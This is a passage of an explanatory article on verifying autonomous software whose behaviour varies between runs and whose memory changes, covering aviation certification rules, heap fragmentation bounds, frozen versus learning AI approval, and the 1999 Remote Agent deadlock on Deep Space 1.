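# Verifying autonomous software whose behaviour varies between runs and whose memory changes as it runs

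## Repeatable behaviour and fixed memory as assumptions of verification

Engineers verify and validate software before relying on it. Verification checks that the software meets its specification, and validation checks that the specified software does what its users need in the real setting. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), gives the usual shorthand, which is that verification is building the system right and validation is building the right system. For example, a brake controller can pass verification but fail validation if it meets a specification that doesn't cover icy roads.

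*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as one that people give a goal and that decides for itself how to achieve it. Its software may include a planner, which searches for a sequence or schedule of actions that meets given goals and constraints, a perception system, which turns camera images and other readings into a representation of the surroundings, neural networks, or an agent built on a language model. Most verification methods were developed for simpler programs, such as engine controllers, that always respond to the same input in the same way and never use more memory than they reserve at start-up. Autonomous software often responds differently to the same input and takes up more memory as it runs.

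### The main methods

In testing, an engineer puts the software in a known starting state, supplies known inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Firesmith and Binder (2016) point out in *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World* that this requires control over the starting state and the inputs. The engineer also needs a clear view of what the software did and a test oracle, the rule or program that decides whether a result is correct. Coverage measures how much of the code, the inputs or the behaviour a set of tests exercised.

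Static analysis derives facts about all runs of a program from its code, without running it. A static analyser might establish that no run reads past the end of an array.

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a model for violations of a stated property. A state is one combination of values and program positions, and a system's state space is the set of all states it can reach. As Pecheur (2000) describes in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, the tool starts from the initial states, applies every permitted move, checks each new state and records it to avoid exploring it again. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there. The number of states grows exponentially with the size of the system, so engineers usually check a simplified model instead of the program. A clean result then applies to the program only to the extent that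 the model represents it accurately. Pecheur notes that a property that holds for a system of four components might fail for five.

A run-time monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports when a stated property is violated. Using one doesn't require predicting every situation, but it checks only the current run and doesn't determine how the system should respond. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should. A monitor can detect this, but someone also has to verify the separate decision about whether the car should brake earlier from then on, keep to easier roads or stop altogether.

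### Four assumptions

All of these methods work best when four things are true of the software.

One assumption of verification is that a test can be repeated. If it can, a pass is evidence of how the software will behave later, and an engineer can reproduce a failure until they find the cause. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, note that determinism makes the root cause of a failure easier to trace. Firesmith and Binder observe that many developers take repeatability for granted, and also assume that each test has a single right outcome. Where tests are not repeatable, bugs appear rarely and intermittently and are hard to reproduce. Pecheur goes further, arguing that when parts of a controller run concurrently, even a successful test does not guarantee correct behaviour in the scenario tested.

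Testers also assume that inputs fall into a manageable number of classes, so that a few examples can stand for the rest. A thermostat, for example, needs few tests beyond those below, at and above its set temperature. According to Pecheur, conventional spacecraft software came close to this because operators on the ground chose and triggered each command sequence, and testers could exercise the sequences one at a time. An autonomous controller has to contain a response to any combination of events. Twenty components with three modes each have about 3.5 billion combinations, even without considering timing or history. Schumann and He (2020), in *MBSwE for Autonomous Systems with Reuse*, a NASA study of gaps in software assurance, give the example of a requirement that the battery voltage must not fall below 10 volts in any unforeseen circumstance. Testers cannot write a complete list of tests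 for circumstances they have not foreseen. Lin and Logsdon (2026), in *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, still call complete specifications and exhaustive testing impractical for learned behaviour.

Memory use should also have a known bound. Static allocation reserves all memory before or during start-up, so an engineer can add up the sizes and compare the total with the hardware's capacity. Dynamic allocation requests and releases blocks from a shared area, called the heap, while the program runs. *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration* (Brat and Jonsson, 2005) describes the traditional rule for embedded software, the kind that runs inside a machine, as allocating memory only at start-up. Certification standards also set requirements for memory use. Schumann and He pair the memory bound with a bound on running time, because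 a component that must run 80 times a second has 12.5 milliseconds to finish each run, and a search that continues until it finds an answer may take longer.

The last assumption is that the program tested is the program that will run. Civil aviation certification rests on this assumption. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) summarises the principle as completely specifying and verifying correct behaviour before operation. Software that learns in service changes after testing. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, concludes that engineers can predict an adaptive system's performance only if they know its learning history.

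### Where non-determinism comes from

Software is non-deterministic when more than one behaviour is possible from the same recorded input and starting state. Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that it depends on what one counts as input and as behaviour. For example, a program that draws random numbers looks non-deterministic if the recorded input includes only the map it was given. If the recorded input also includes the seed, the number from which a pseudo-random generator computes its whole sequence, the same program repeats exactly.

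So for each source of variation it helps to ask what a recording would need to contain.

| Source | What differs between runs | What an exact replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | The numbers drawn | The seed |
| Task scheduling | The order in which concurrent tasks read and write shared data | Every task switch and message, in order |
| Time-limited search | How far the search gets before time runs out | The number of steps completed |
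| Arithmetic order | The rounding error in sums that parallel processors add in different orders | The order of operations |
| Environment | Sensor readings, hardware faults, the actions of people nearby | Every outside input, with its timing |
| Learning | Parameters that earlier experience has altered | The parameters at the start of the run |

A full record of task switches is far larger than a seed, which is one number, and making the record can disturb the timing that the engineer wants to study. This is a problem when studying race conditions, which are faults caused by scheduling that appear only under certain relative timings of concurrent tasks.

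Not every variation matters. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the processor cycle in which a calculation happens may shift a lot from one control frame to the next, but that it probably matters only whether the whole computation finishes before the deadline. They found the words "deterministic" and "nondeterministic" so muddled that they dropped both from the rest of their study. Learning algorithms are one source of this confusion. Schumann and He note that control engineers often call an algorithm "non-deterministic" if its output depends on its entire past, even though it reproduces the same run exactly when it gets the same data from the beginning.

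### Hard to predict, and permitted to vary

A neural network can be entirely repeatable and still be difficult to test. AIAA explains that training may involve random trials, but the finished network usually gives the same response to the same state, while a slightly different state may produce a drastically different action. A tester therefore cannot assume that one input represents a whole class of similar inputs. Schumann and He note that the code that evaluates a network is so short that a handful of tests exercises all of it. Full code coverage does not show whether the answers are right, because the network's behaviour depends on its numerical weights. Running one test a thousand times is a sensible way to look for a race condition, but it is wasted effort on a network with fixed weights, which needs a thousand different inputs.

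Formal methods, the mathematical branch of verification, give the word yet another meaning. There a model is non-deterministic if it permits more than one next step. A model of a radio link might allow each message either to arrive or to vanish, and a model checker follows both branches. Sirjani, in *Taming the Power of Nondeterminism*, treats a specification as a set of admissible behaviours which design then narrows, and writes the process as a chain:

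I ⊑ … ⊑ M₁ ⊑ M₀

M₀ is the loosest model, I is the finished implementation, and the symbol ⊑ means "refines", meaning that the right side permits everything the left side can do. If no behaviour of M₀ reaches an unsafe state, no behaviour of I does. Sirjani would include people and AI components in the same scheme by treating their outputs as free choices from a set.

An engineer can verify a system by assuming that a component's behaviour stays within a given set, without knowing why the component behaves as it does. The guarantee holds only if the real component stays within that set, and a set wide enough to be a safe assumption may be too wide to prove anything useful about. The set also doesn't show how likely each behaviour is unless someone adds probabilities.

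Others prefer to remove the variation. Lohstroh, Menard and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Lingua Franca for Deterministic Concurrent Systems*, warn that programs built from message-passing components can behave in unintended ways, and are harder to test rigorously, unless the designer constrains how the components interact. In an earlier article, *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee argues that deterministic models of computers joined to physical processes are possible and practical, although the usual ways of combining the two lose determinism. The disagreement is partly about tools, since a model checker can go back and explore the other branch, while a tester sees only the branch taken in that run.

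### Two senses of dynamic memory

"Dynamic memory" can mean dynamic allocation, as defined above. It can also mean changing memory structures, which are data whose size, links or contents change during operation and affect what the software does later. Examples include a plan, a list of tracked objects or an agent's stored notes.

With dynamic allocation, a program may fail to release blocks until none remain (a leak), or keep using a block after releasing it. Dynamic allocation also complicates model checking, because the tool has to represent and compare states, as Pecheur notes, and the same list stored at two different addresses can look like two states. Data structures that change make testing harder even when their memory locations are fixed. The software's next action depends on what earlier events wrote there, so a tester has to cover sequences of earlier events as well as inputs.

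Dynamic memory allocation and behaviour that depends on stored data can each occur without the other. PLEXIL, a plan-execution system that NASA uses on many missions, needs no dynamic allocation, according to Schumann and He, but the plan it holds determines everything it does. Conversely, a program might allocate a heap block for each camera image, send the image to Earth and release the block, without affecting any later decision. Banning the heap would make the second program's memory use easier to bound, but it would not reduce the variety of plans that PLEXIL may have to execute.

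### A route planner worked through

Suppose a wheeled robot has a planner that receives a map, a start and a goal. The planner builds a tree of positions that the robot can reach from the start. It repeatedly draws a random point on the map, finds the nearest position in the tree and tries a short straight move from there towards the point. If the move clears every obstacle, the planner adds the new position to the tree as a node, which takes 64 bytes of memory. The planner keeps the shortest route to the goal it has found so far and returns it after two seconds.

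If a robot's planner takes its random seed from the clock, two runs on the same map grow different search trees, and one may find a narrow gap between rocks that the other misses, so the test is not repeatable. Fixing the seed in the laboratory makes it repeatable, but the tester then learns about only one sequence of random draws, and the robot will use others in the field unless its seed is fixed there too.

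Even with a fixed seed, the planner's time limit can make its behaviour vary between runs. In two seconds, the planner adds 40,000 nodes on an idle processor but 30,000 on one that is also compressing images. If node 34,000 opens a shorter route north of a crater, the robot goes north when the processor is idle and south when it is busy, with the same map, code and seed. Processor load is therefore an input, but the list of input classes omits it.

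Both routes may be good, which is a problem for the oracle. Firesmith and Binder say that the success criterion for such software is a set of outcomes rather than a single one. Here the oracle could check that the route begins at the start, ends at the goal and touches no obstacle. Checking that it is short enough is harder, because the oracle needs an estimate of the shortest possible route, and producing one requires another planner. Firesmith and Binder also list the need for an oracle as complex as the system among the difficulties.

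The tree grows as the planner runs, and the code sets no limit on its memory. It takes 2.56 megabytes on the idle machine and 1.92 on the busy one, and it would take 5.12 on a processor twice as fast. The designer can impose a limit by reserving an array for 50,000 nodes, or 3.2 megabytes, at start-up. On a difficult map, however, the planner may then fill the array and stop before it has found any route. Whether the robot's users can accept that is a question for validation.

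The remaining assumption fails if the planner saves work by keeping its tree from one drive to the next. The array still has a fixed size, so the planner still complies with a rule against dynamic allocation. But Monday's tree now affects Tuesday's route. If the planner mistook a shadow for a boulder on Monday, the branches that would have crossed it are missing on Tuesday. Testers who began every trial with an empty tree therefore tested the planner only as it runs on the robot's first day.

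### How much of the old discipline survives

Brat and Jonsson made the general form of this argument in 2005, while working on planetary rover software at NASA's Ames Research Center. They started from the caution of mission managers. NASA had lost both spacecraft of its 1998 Mars Surveyor missions, at a cost of more than $300 million, although the systems aboard were fairly simple. Embedded programmers had long accepted restrictions such as allocating memory only at start-up, which favoured arrays over lists that can grow. These restrictions made the code somewhat suited to advanced automated verification, but Brat and Jonsson wrote that hardly any of them hold for autonomous systems.

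They thought some parts of a rover's software were more affected than others. The controllers for wheels and cameras resembled ordinary embedded code, and they expected static analysers to cope with it. Model checkers at the time could handle a few thousand lines, which was enough for a controller. The planner was harder to verify because it exists to find intricate solutions in very large state spaces, and they considered it "somewhat futile" to hope to search the same space with a verification tool. Its plans are also lists and trees, which existing tools handled badly. They proposed instead to check the planner's model of the rover, its basic operations on plans, and each component separately under stated assumptions about the rest. They also wanted to generate code automatically, partly to control its structure and bring back some of the lost restrictions.

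Brat and Jonsson's 2005 argument is persuasive for planners but too broad for autonomous software in general. They offer no survey to support "hardly any", and Schumann and He's catalogue, published fifteen years later, contains several exceptions. A neural network trained in advance runs in fixed memory and fixed time, as does a Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating position from noisy sensors. A program that reasons about probable faults can also meet both bounds if engineers first compile its graph of causes into a fixed sequence of arithmetic. The catalogue does support the argument about discrete search and learning during operation. Neither has a limit on running time, and discrete search typically needs dynamic memory, while learning may need it.

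Leahy and colleagues, writing in 2024 for a working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, instead trace the difficulty to uncertainty about the environment and to the legal, ethical and social context of decisions. They do not discuss memory allocation. Their paper deals with the behaviour of whole systems, a level at which the heap is not visible, so the omission does not show that anyone had solved the memory problem, which Schumann and He still listed as a gap in 2020.

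Both papers say that the models inside an autonomous system need verification along with the code that uses them, and Leahy and colleagues want measures of coverage and complexity for models like those that exist for code. Both also doubt that verification at a desk is enough. Brat and Jonsson considered field testing unavoidable because a controller's assumptions about its hardware may be wrong. Leahy and colleagues add that field testing is limited too, because carmakers would have to put unverified cars on the road for a very long time to show that a car has fewer than one accident per million hours.

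The later paper goes furthest on software that changes after release. Brat and Jonsson mostly had in mind a planner that engineers verify and then launch. Leahy and colleagues want a system that learns, or that meets conditions outside its original tests, to work out how far the change has weakened its verification and to warn its users. More ambitiously, the system might run new simulations and tests on itself, but then someone would also have to verify the component that runs them.

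## Aviation rules on memory and repeatable behaviour

Civil aviation has written these assumptions into its approval process. The main standard for software aboard civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C. Manufacturers follow it to show regulators that their software is fit to fly, and the evidence they need depends on how much harm a failure could do. The standard has five levels, based on whether a failure could be catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C) or minor (D), or would have no effect on safety (E).

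### Tests, coverage and traceability

Engineers working to DO-178C derive tests from written requirements and test both normal and abnormal inputs. They also link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. *Verification & Validation for PHM* (Brat, 2010) lists this traceability, requirements-based tests and structural coverage among the main elements of the previous edition, DO-178B, and DO-178C retains all three.

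Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests exercise. If they never reach some line, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line has no purpose. Saleab, Sax and colleagues (2024), in *Low-level memory and timing analysis of flight code for unmanned aerial systems*, explain that level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose an aircraft permits reverse thrust only if its wheels are on the ground and its engines are idling. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one for each condition with only that condition false. Lower levels need only statement or branch coverage. NASA's *HR-39*, guidance for crewed spacecraft that must keep their crews alive without contact with Earth, also calls for complete MC/DC of safety-critical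 code.

Aviation certification depends on predictable behaviour at several points. Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues call repeatable test results "a key cornerstone of certification" in *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Traceability depends on a person being able to explain why each piece of code is there. Manufacturers must also supply a worst-case execution time, which exists only if every loop and search has a limit.

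Variation within known limits is acceptable. Saleab and colleagues timed the flight controller of an electric aircraft that hovers on ten motors. Turning on the processor's cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, made the controller about 2.8 times faster but made its timing harder to predict. The slowest run they observed finished well within the controller's 20-millisecond cycle, but they needed a worst-case analysis to cover flights they had not simulated.

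They also found a timing variation that they had to remove. The sensor unit and the flight computer both worked in 20-millisecond cycles but used separate clocks. As the clocks drifted apart, the age of the sensor data when the controller used them gradually rose to 20 milliseconds and then dropped back to zero, so the delay in the control loop varied even though the code stayed the same. The team made the computer lengthen or shorten its waiting time by a millisecond whenever the gap strayed too far from 4 milliseconds.

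### Dynamic allocation under DO-178C

Saleab and colleagues also write that explicit heap allocation is "not allowed in flight code", and they cite DO-178C. This is a common description of the standard, but DO-178C contains no such ban. In a paper comparing the standard with its supplement for object-oriented software, the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2020), a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, identifies three paragraphs of DO-178C that deal with memory management:

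- Paragraph 6.3.4.f makes stack use, memory use and worst-case timing part of the review of source code.
- Paragraph 6.3.5.a concerns the review of the linked program, including its memory map.
- Paragraph 6.4.3.a concerns tests on the target hardware, which can reveal errors such as a stack overflow.

Level D software does not have to satisfy any of them. DO-178C mentions excluding "dynamic objects" only as an example of a constraint that a project might put in its own design standards. A manufacturer may use the heap if it can show that the program's memory use is correct and stays within the hardware's capacity.

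Showing this is much easier for the stack, the memory that holds a function's local variables until the function ends. Saleab and colleagues ruled out functions that call themselves, then added up the stack space each function needs along the deepest chain of calls, and got 9,120 bytes. They then filled the stack with a marker value, ran the software and counted 9,264 overwritten bytes. The difference is the small amount of stack the operating system uses. The same calculation doesn't work for the heap, because a program can release heap blocks in any order. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, conventional projects either use pools of fixed size or make every allocation during start-up and then switch allocation off.

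### Seven memory hazards in DO-332

Object-oriented programs create and discard data constantly, so RTCA published DO-332, a supplement for them, alongside DO-178C. Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178C brings modern technology to safety-critical software development* notes that DO-332 also covers dynamic memory in older, procedural styles of programming. DO-332 requires the software's architecture to include a strategy for memory management. From level C upwards, developers must also verify that their memory management is robust.

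*Dynamic Memory Management in Critical Embedded Software*, by Comar, Dross and colleagues, sets out the seven hazards that DO-332 lists.

| Hazard | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous references | The allocator gives a new obstacle the address of a waypoint still in use, and each overwrites the other |
| Fragmentation starvation | Eight kilobytes are free in separate one-kilobyte gaps, and a request for two kilobytes fails |
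| Deallocation starvation | A planner forgets its rejected plans without releasing their memory, until none remains |
| Heap exhaustion | Six hundred aircraft appear on a tracker with room for five hundred |
| Premature deallocation | One task releases a camera image while another is searching it for a runway |
| Lost update or stale reference | The memory manager moves a route, and a task writes a correction to the old address |
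| Unbounded allocation time | The allocator searches thousands of free blocks, and the controller misses its deadline |

### Coding rules against allocation after start-up

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds the agency's Mars rovers, is stricter. Its C coding standard forbids dynamic memory allocation after a task has initialised. Rule 206 of the C++ standard for the Joint Strike Fighter, a US combat aircraft, is similar. Its rationale, which *memory allocation safety critical* (2015) reproduces, is that repeated allocation and release can fragment the heap and cause "non-deterministic delays".

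DO-178C allows any method but requires evidence that it works, while the coding rule removes the need for most of that evidence. Comar and colleagues point out that if a program never releases memory, the only remaining requirement is that its start-up allocations succeed. But the designer must then reserve enough memory for the worst case of every data structure at once. A drone might need a large search tree while it plans and a long list of obstacles while it flies through a crowded area, and neither structure can use the other's spare memory.

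Programmers can also follow the rule without gaining much safety. They can reserve one large array at start-up and write functions that allocate and free pieces of it. The program then never uses the heap after start-up, but it can still free a piece too early or run out of space. The rule also may not cover code from outside the team, and NASA's Spirit rover ran out of memory in 2004 under a similar convention.

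AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and their suppliers, instead permits memory allocation under certain conditions. *Rule A18-5-5 (required, toolchain, partially automated)* requires memory functions to have a worst-case execution time, avoid fragmentation, mismatched releases and running out of memory, and not depend on unpredictable calls to the operating system's kernel.

### Fragmentation and Robson's bound

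Avoiding fragmentation is difficult if blocks differ in size. Suppose a program fills a 16-unit heap with one-unit blocks and then releases every second one, so that it still holds units 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15:

`■ □ ■ □ ■ □ ■ □ ■ □ ■ □ ■ □ ■ □`

Eight units are free, but no two are adjacent, so a request for a two-unit block fails. The allocator cannot close the gaps by moving blocks, because the program is using their addresses.

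A larger heap would help, and in the 1970s the computer scientist J. M. Robson worked out how large it has to be. Let M be the most memory that the program ever holds at once, and n the size of its largest block. Suppose that every block size is a power of two, that M is a multiple of n and that blocks never move. The best possible allocator then needs a heap of

M(1 + ½ log₂ n) − n + 1

units to be certain of meeting every request. With M = 16 and n = 2, as in the example, the answer is 23.

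A short argument shows that no allocator can manage with fewer than 23 units. The program requests 16 one-unit blocks, which the allocator can place anywhere. At least eight of them must have addresses of the same parity, say odd. The program keeps eight blocks at odd addresses, releases the rest and requests four two-unit blocks, which brings its total back to 16 units. Any two neighbouring units include exactly one odd address, so the program now occupies twelve different odd addresses. The first and last of these are at least 22 apart, so the heap has at least 23 units. If n is larger, the program can repeat the process with bigger blocks, and each doubling of n adds roughly M/2 units to the lower bound.

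A more realistic case has units of 16 bytes, a program that never holds more than 1 megabyte (65,536 units) and a largest block of 4 kilobytes (256 units). The bound is 65,536 × 5 − 256 + 1 = 327,425 units, or about 5 megabytes. If block sizes are not powers of two, rounding each one up to the next power of two gives a safe figure but can require up to twice the memory. Common allocators can also need more memory than the best possible one. Robson found that an allocator that always takes the first gap large enough can need about M log₂ n, which is 8 megabytes here. One that always takes the smallest gap that fits can need close to M × n.

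Ordinary programs rarely come near these figures, because they don't release blocks in the worst order. But an engineer who must guarantee that allocation never fails has to either provide that much memory or prove that the program cannot need it.

### Pools, constant-time allocators and ownership

A pool is a fixed number of slots of the same size. Any free slot fits any request, so the pool's free space cannot break into pieces too small to use, and taking or returning a slot is quick and predictable. Comar and colleagues show the drawback with a program that stores messages of different lengths and so needs a separate pool for each range of sizes. A 65-byte message in a 128-byte slot wastes nearly half the slot, and when the 128-byte pool is full, the program cannot store that message in an empty 64-byte slot. The program can also mistakenly use a slot after returning it.

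Constant-time allocators handle blocks of many sizes. One of them, Two-Level Segregated Fit, sorts free blocks into lists by size and keeps a row of bits that marks which lists are not empty. To meet a request, it takes a block from the first marked list whose blocks are all large enough, without searching further. When the program releases a block, the allocator merges it with any free neighbours. The work does not grow with the number of blocks, which addresses DO-332's timing hazard. Memory can still fragment, however, so the two-unit request above would still fail.

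Programming languages can prevent other errors. In Rust and in SPARK, a version of Ada for formal verification, each block of memory has one owner at a time, and only the owner can release it. The tools check this before the program runs. Comar and colleagues, who work for companies that develop tools for these languages, find that ownership prevents premature release and leaks, but that the application must still handle fragmentation and running out of memory. Ownership also suits lists and trees better than structures with shared parts. For example, the rules do not directly allow a plan whose activities all point to one another through timing constraints.

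Automatic garbage collection, in which the system finds and releases unused memory, handles every memory hazard in DO-332 except running out of memory. Developers of critical software seldom use it, because certifying the collector is expensive. Under every technique in DO-332, the application is still responsible for not needing more memory than is available. Developers of autonomous software therefore have to limit the number of obstacles, plans or observations the software stores, and decide what the system does when it reaches the limit.

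### Frozen models and models that learn in service

Machine learning raises a different problem, because engineers approve a particular version of the software. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in July 2024, separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Learned AI finishes training before approval and stays fixed in operation. The manufacturer may collect data in flight and train a new version, but that version needs its own assurance before release. Learning AI keeps changing in operation. A model that updated itself once a second would go through 3,600 versions in a one-hour flight, and nobody could approve each one. The FAA concludes that assurance for such systems has to address the learning process.

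Freezing a model makes tests repeatable, but it does not make the model's requirements traceable. In conventional software, an engineer breaks an aircraft requirement down into smaller ones until each corresponds to some code. Nobody can do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. The FAA therefore considers its existing software guidance, which explains how to show that a system meets the regulations, inadequate for frozen models. It expects the regulations themselves to be adequate, since they require only that a system does its job and that the designer has dealt with its failures.

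### The rules in late 2026

SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and vehicle industries, and EUROCAE are developing a standard to fill this gap, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes a first issue that covers only supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, and requires them to stay fixed after training. The first issue also goes no higher than level C, so it excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, has a target of June 2027.

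The same page describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but the FAA calls frozen models "fixed and deterministic". The FAA's wording fits the first issue better, because the models it covers no longer change.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also still at the proposal stage. In November 2025, its notice NPA 2025-07 proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, builds on earlier guidance on systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026, but EASA (2026) listed only the first when it summarised its work for Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026. EASA's separate draft guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of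 its AI Concept Paper, goes further, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no person present, as EASA (2026) announced in June. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

The FAA's position still rests on its 2024 roadmap, which scheduled draft policy papers for the end of 2024 and papers on particular uses of machine learning for early 2026, but gave no date for general advisory circulars. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* showed no drafts in late September 2026. Meanwhile, the agency settles requirements with applicants project by project. It gives learning AI a lower priority and expects such systems to stay in early research for more than three years from 2024.

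### The argument over learning in flight

The main safety argument for restricting learning in service is that a system can get worse after approval. The FAA warns that it may learn from unusual or inaccurate data and gradually lose the safety its designers demonstrated. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the report of a three-year US project, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes even for frozen models. The Aerospace Industries Association, the US manufacturers' trade body, argues in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* that current certification largely suits frozen models and that regulators should not hold AI to a higher standard than other software with the same risk. It agrees that learning systems need new approaches.

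Sarathy and colleagues, two of whom worked for the drone manufacturer Northrop Grumman, argue that the current process excludes useful designs. Their best example is a method from Claire Tomlin's group at the University of California, Berkeley, in which an unmanned rotorcraft learns rules of safe operation during flight and works backwards from them to find paths that remain safe. Safety is part of the algorithm, but nobody knows the exact control law in advance, so regulators cannot approve it under the current process. They also cite a 2018 National Academies recommendation that regulators allow drone operations that reduce total risk to society, even if they add some risk to aviation.

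For many uses, freezing the model probably has little disadvantage. A network that recognises runways can learn on the ground from a whole fleet's images, and the manufacturer can test each new version before release. The disadvantage is greater when the aircraft itself changes during a flight, for example through ice or damage to a wing, because an update next month would be too late. Sarathy and colleagues would accept unpredictable software in such cases if verified software limits what it can do. The standards body ASTM has published a practice for this arrangement, F3269. The FAA plans to gain experience on small drones first, which would be a sensible way to try it.

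The distinction between frozen and learning models also leaves out some software that changes in service. An aircraft route planner that kept its search tree between flights, like the robot's planner, would have fixed code and no training, so DO-178C would probably treat it as ordinary software. The engineers themselves would have to think of testing how earlier flights affect it.

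## Remote Agent's deadlock in flight

In May 1999 NASA let an AI system run a spacecraft for the first time. NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL had built the system, Remote Agent, and it controlled Deep Space 1, a probe for testing twelve new technologies. Operators gave Remote Agent goals, such as running the ion engine for up to twelve hours, and it worked out the commands itself instead of following a timed list. It consisted of a planner, a fault-diagnosis program and an executive, which carried out the plans by running many tasks concurrently.

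Remote Agent did not follow the rule about fixed memory, because much of it was written in LISP, which relies on the heap and garbage collection. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, reports that it had 32 of the spacecraft's 128 megabytes of memory, and that its use peaked at about 29 megabytes in ground tests and stayed below that in flight. Memory caused no trouble, but the software deadlocked in flight because its behaviour varied between runs.

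Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday 17 May. At about seven the next morning, engineers noticed that it had not given the command to stop the ion engine. The spacecraft was healthy and the software was still running, but the executive was no longer carrying out its plan. Two of its tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

### A signal between the check and the sleep

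The executive's tasks coordinate through events. Each event has a counter that goes up by one whenever a task signals it, and a task with nothing to do can sleep until the next signal. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty code, which is a short loop in one task. Call it task A. On each pass, task A does the following:

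1. It compares the counter of event 1 with the value it saved on the previous pass.
2. If the two are equal, it sleeps until the next signal of event 1.
3. It saves the counter's current value.
4. It signals event 2.

Task B waits for event 2 and then signals event 1. The counter is there in case B signals while A is busy with another part of the loop. A then finds that the counter has changed on its next pass and skips the sleep.

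Suppose that A has saved the value 7. B's signal, which raises the counter to 8, can come at three points.

| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| B signals, A checks | A compares 7 with 8 and carries on without sleeping |
| A checks, A sleeps, B signals | A compares 7 with 7 and sleeps, and the signal wakes it |
| A checks, B signals, A sleeps | A compares 7 with 7, the signal arrives while A is still awake and so wakes nothing, and A then sleeps |

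In the last case, A stays asleep until B signals event 1 again. B will do that only after A signals event 2, which A can't do while it is asleep.

The remedy is a critical section, a stretch of code during which the scheduler may not switch to a competing task. If the check and the sleep are in one critical section, B's signal must come before both or after both, and either order works.

The counter made the fault rarer but did not remove it. A loses a signal only if it arrives in the brief gap between checking the counter and going to sleep. Without the counter, A would have lost every signal that arrived while it was busy, and testers would probably have noticed.

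### Why the ground tests missed it

Code coverage does not help find this fault. Together, the two orders that work cover both branches of the check, so tests could run every line of the loop, and even satisfy MC/DC, the coverage criterion for the most critical aircraft software, without producing the order that fails.

Testers would need to cover orderings as well as code, and there are a great many of them. If one task has m steps and another has n, the number of ways to interleave them is

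(m + n)! / (m! × n!)

For two tasks of ten steps each, this is 184,756. A third task of ten steps raises it to about 5.6 trillion.

These numbers are only part of the explanation, because a fault can occur in a large share of the orderings. Suppose that A's check is its fifth step and its sleep is the sixth, and that B's signal is also its fifth step. The signal then arrives between A's check and its sleep in 31,752 of the 184,756 orderings, or about 17%. A tester who picked orderings at random would have about a 99% chance of finding the deadlock within two dozen runs. But a real scheduler switches tasks at moments that depend on the processor, the operating system and whatever else is running, so a thousand tests on the same machine may repeat a handful of orderings.

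Havelund and colleagues report that the fault did not appear in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight system testbed. In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the computer scientist Nicola Muscettola says that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without encountering the fault. If those runs had been independent and timed like the flight, they would have shown with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a thousand deadlocks. Either the flight was very unlucky or, more probably, its timing differed from that of the tests.

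Most of the tests ran on equipment that differed from the spacecraft. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports more than 300 tests on the fastest simulators, repeated for six releases of the software; ten on a testbed with a flight computer and spare flight hardware, repeated for two releases; and two on the spacecraft's main testbed. The fast simulators could run at seven times real speed and skip long idle periods. Nayak and colleagues justify this approach by pointing out that the interface between Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software was the same on every platform. This is a good argument for using the simulators to find wrong commands but a poor one for using them to find race conditions, because a faster processor and skipped idle time change the relative timing of the tasks.

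### The same mistake in 1997

Two years before the flight, a group at Ames had found this kind of fault elsewhere in the executive. In April and May 1997 they studied its core services with SPIN, a model checker for concurrent programs.

These services keep tasks from interfering with each other. For example, one task may need the camera on while another needs it off. Each must first lock the camera's on/off property in a table, and only the task that holds the lock may set it. A background task called the daemon compares the table with a database of the spacecraft's actual condition. If a locked property no longer holds, for example because the camera has failed, the daemon must stop the tasks that rely on that property.

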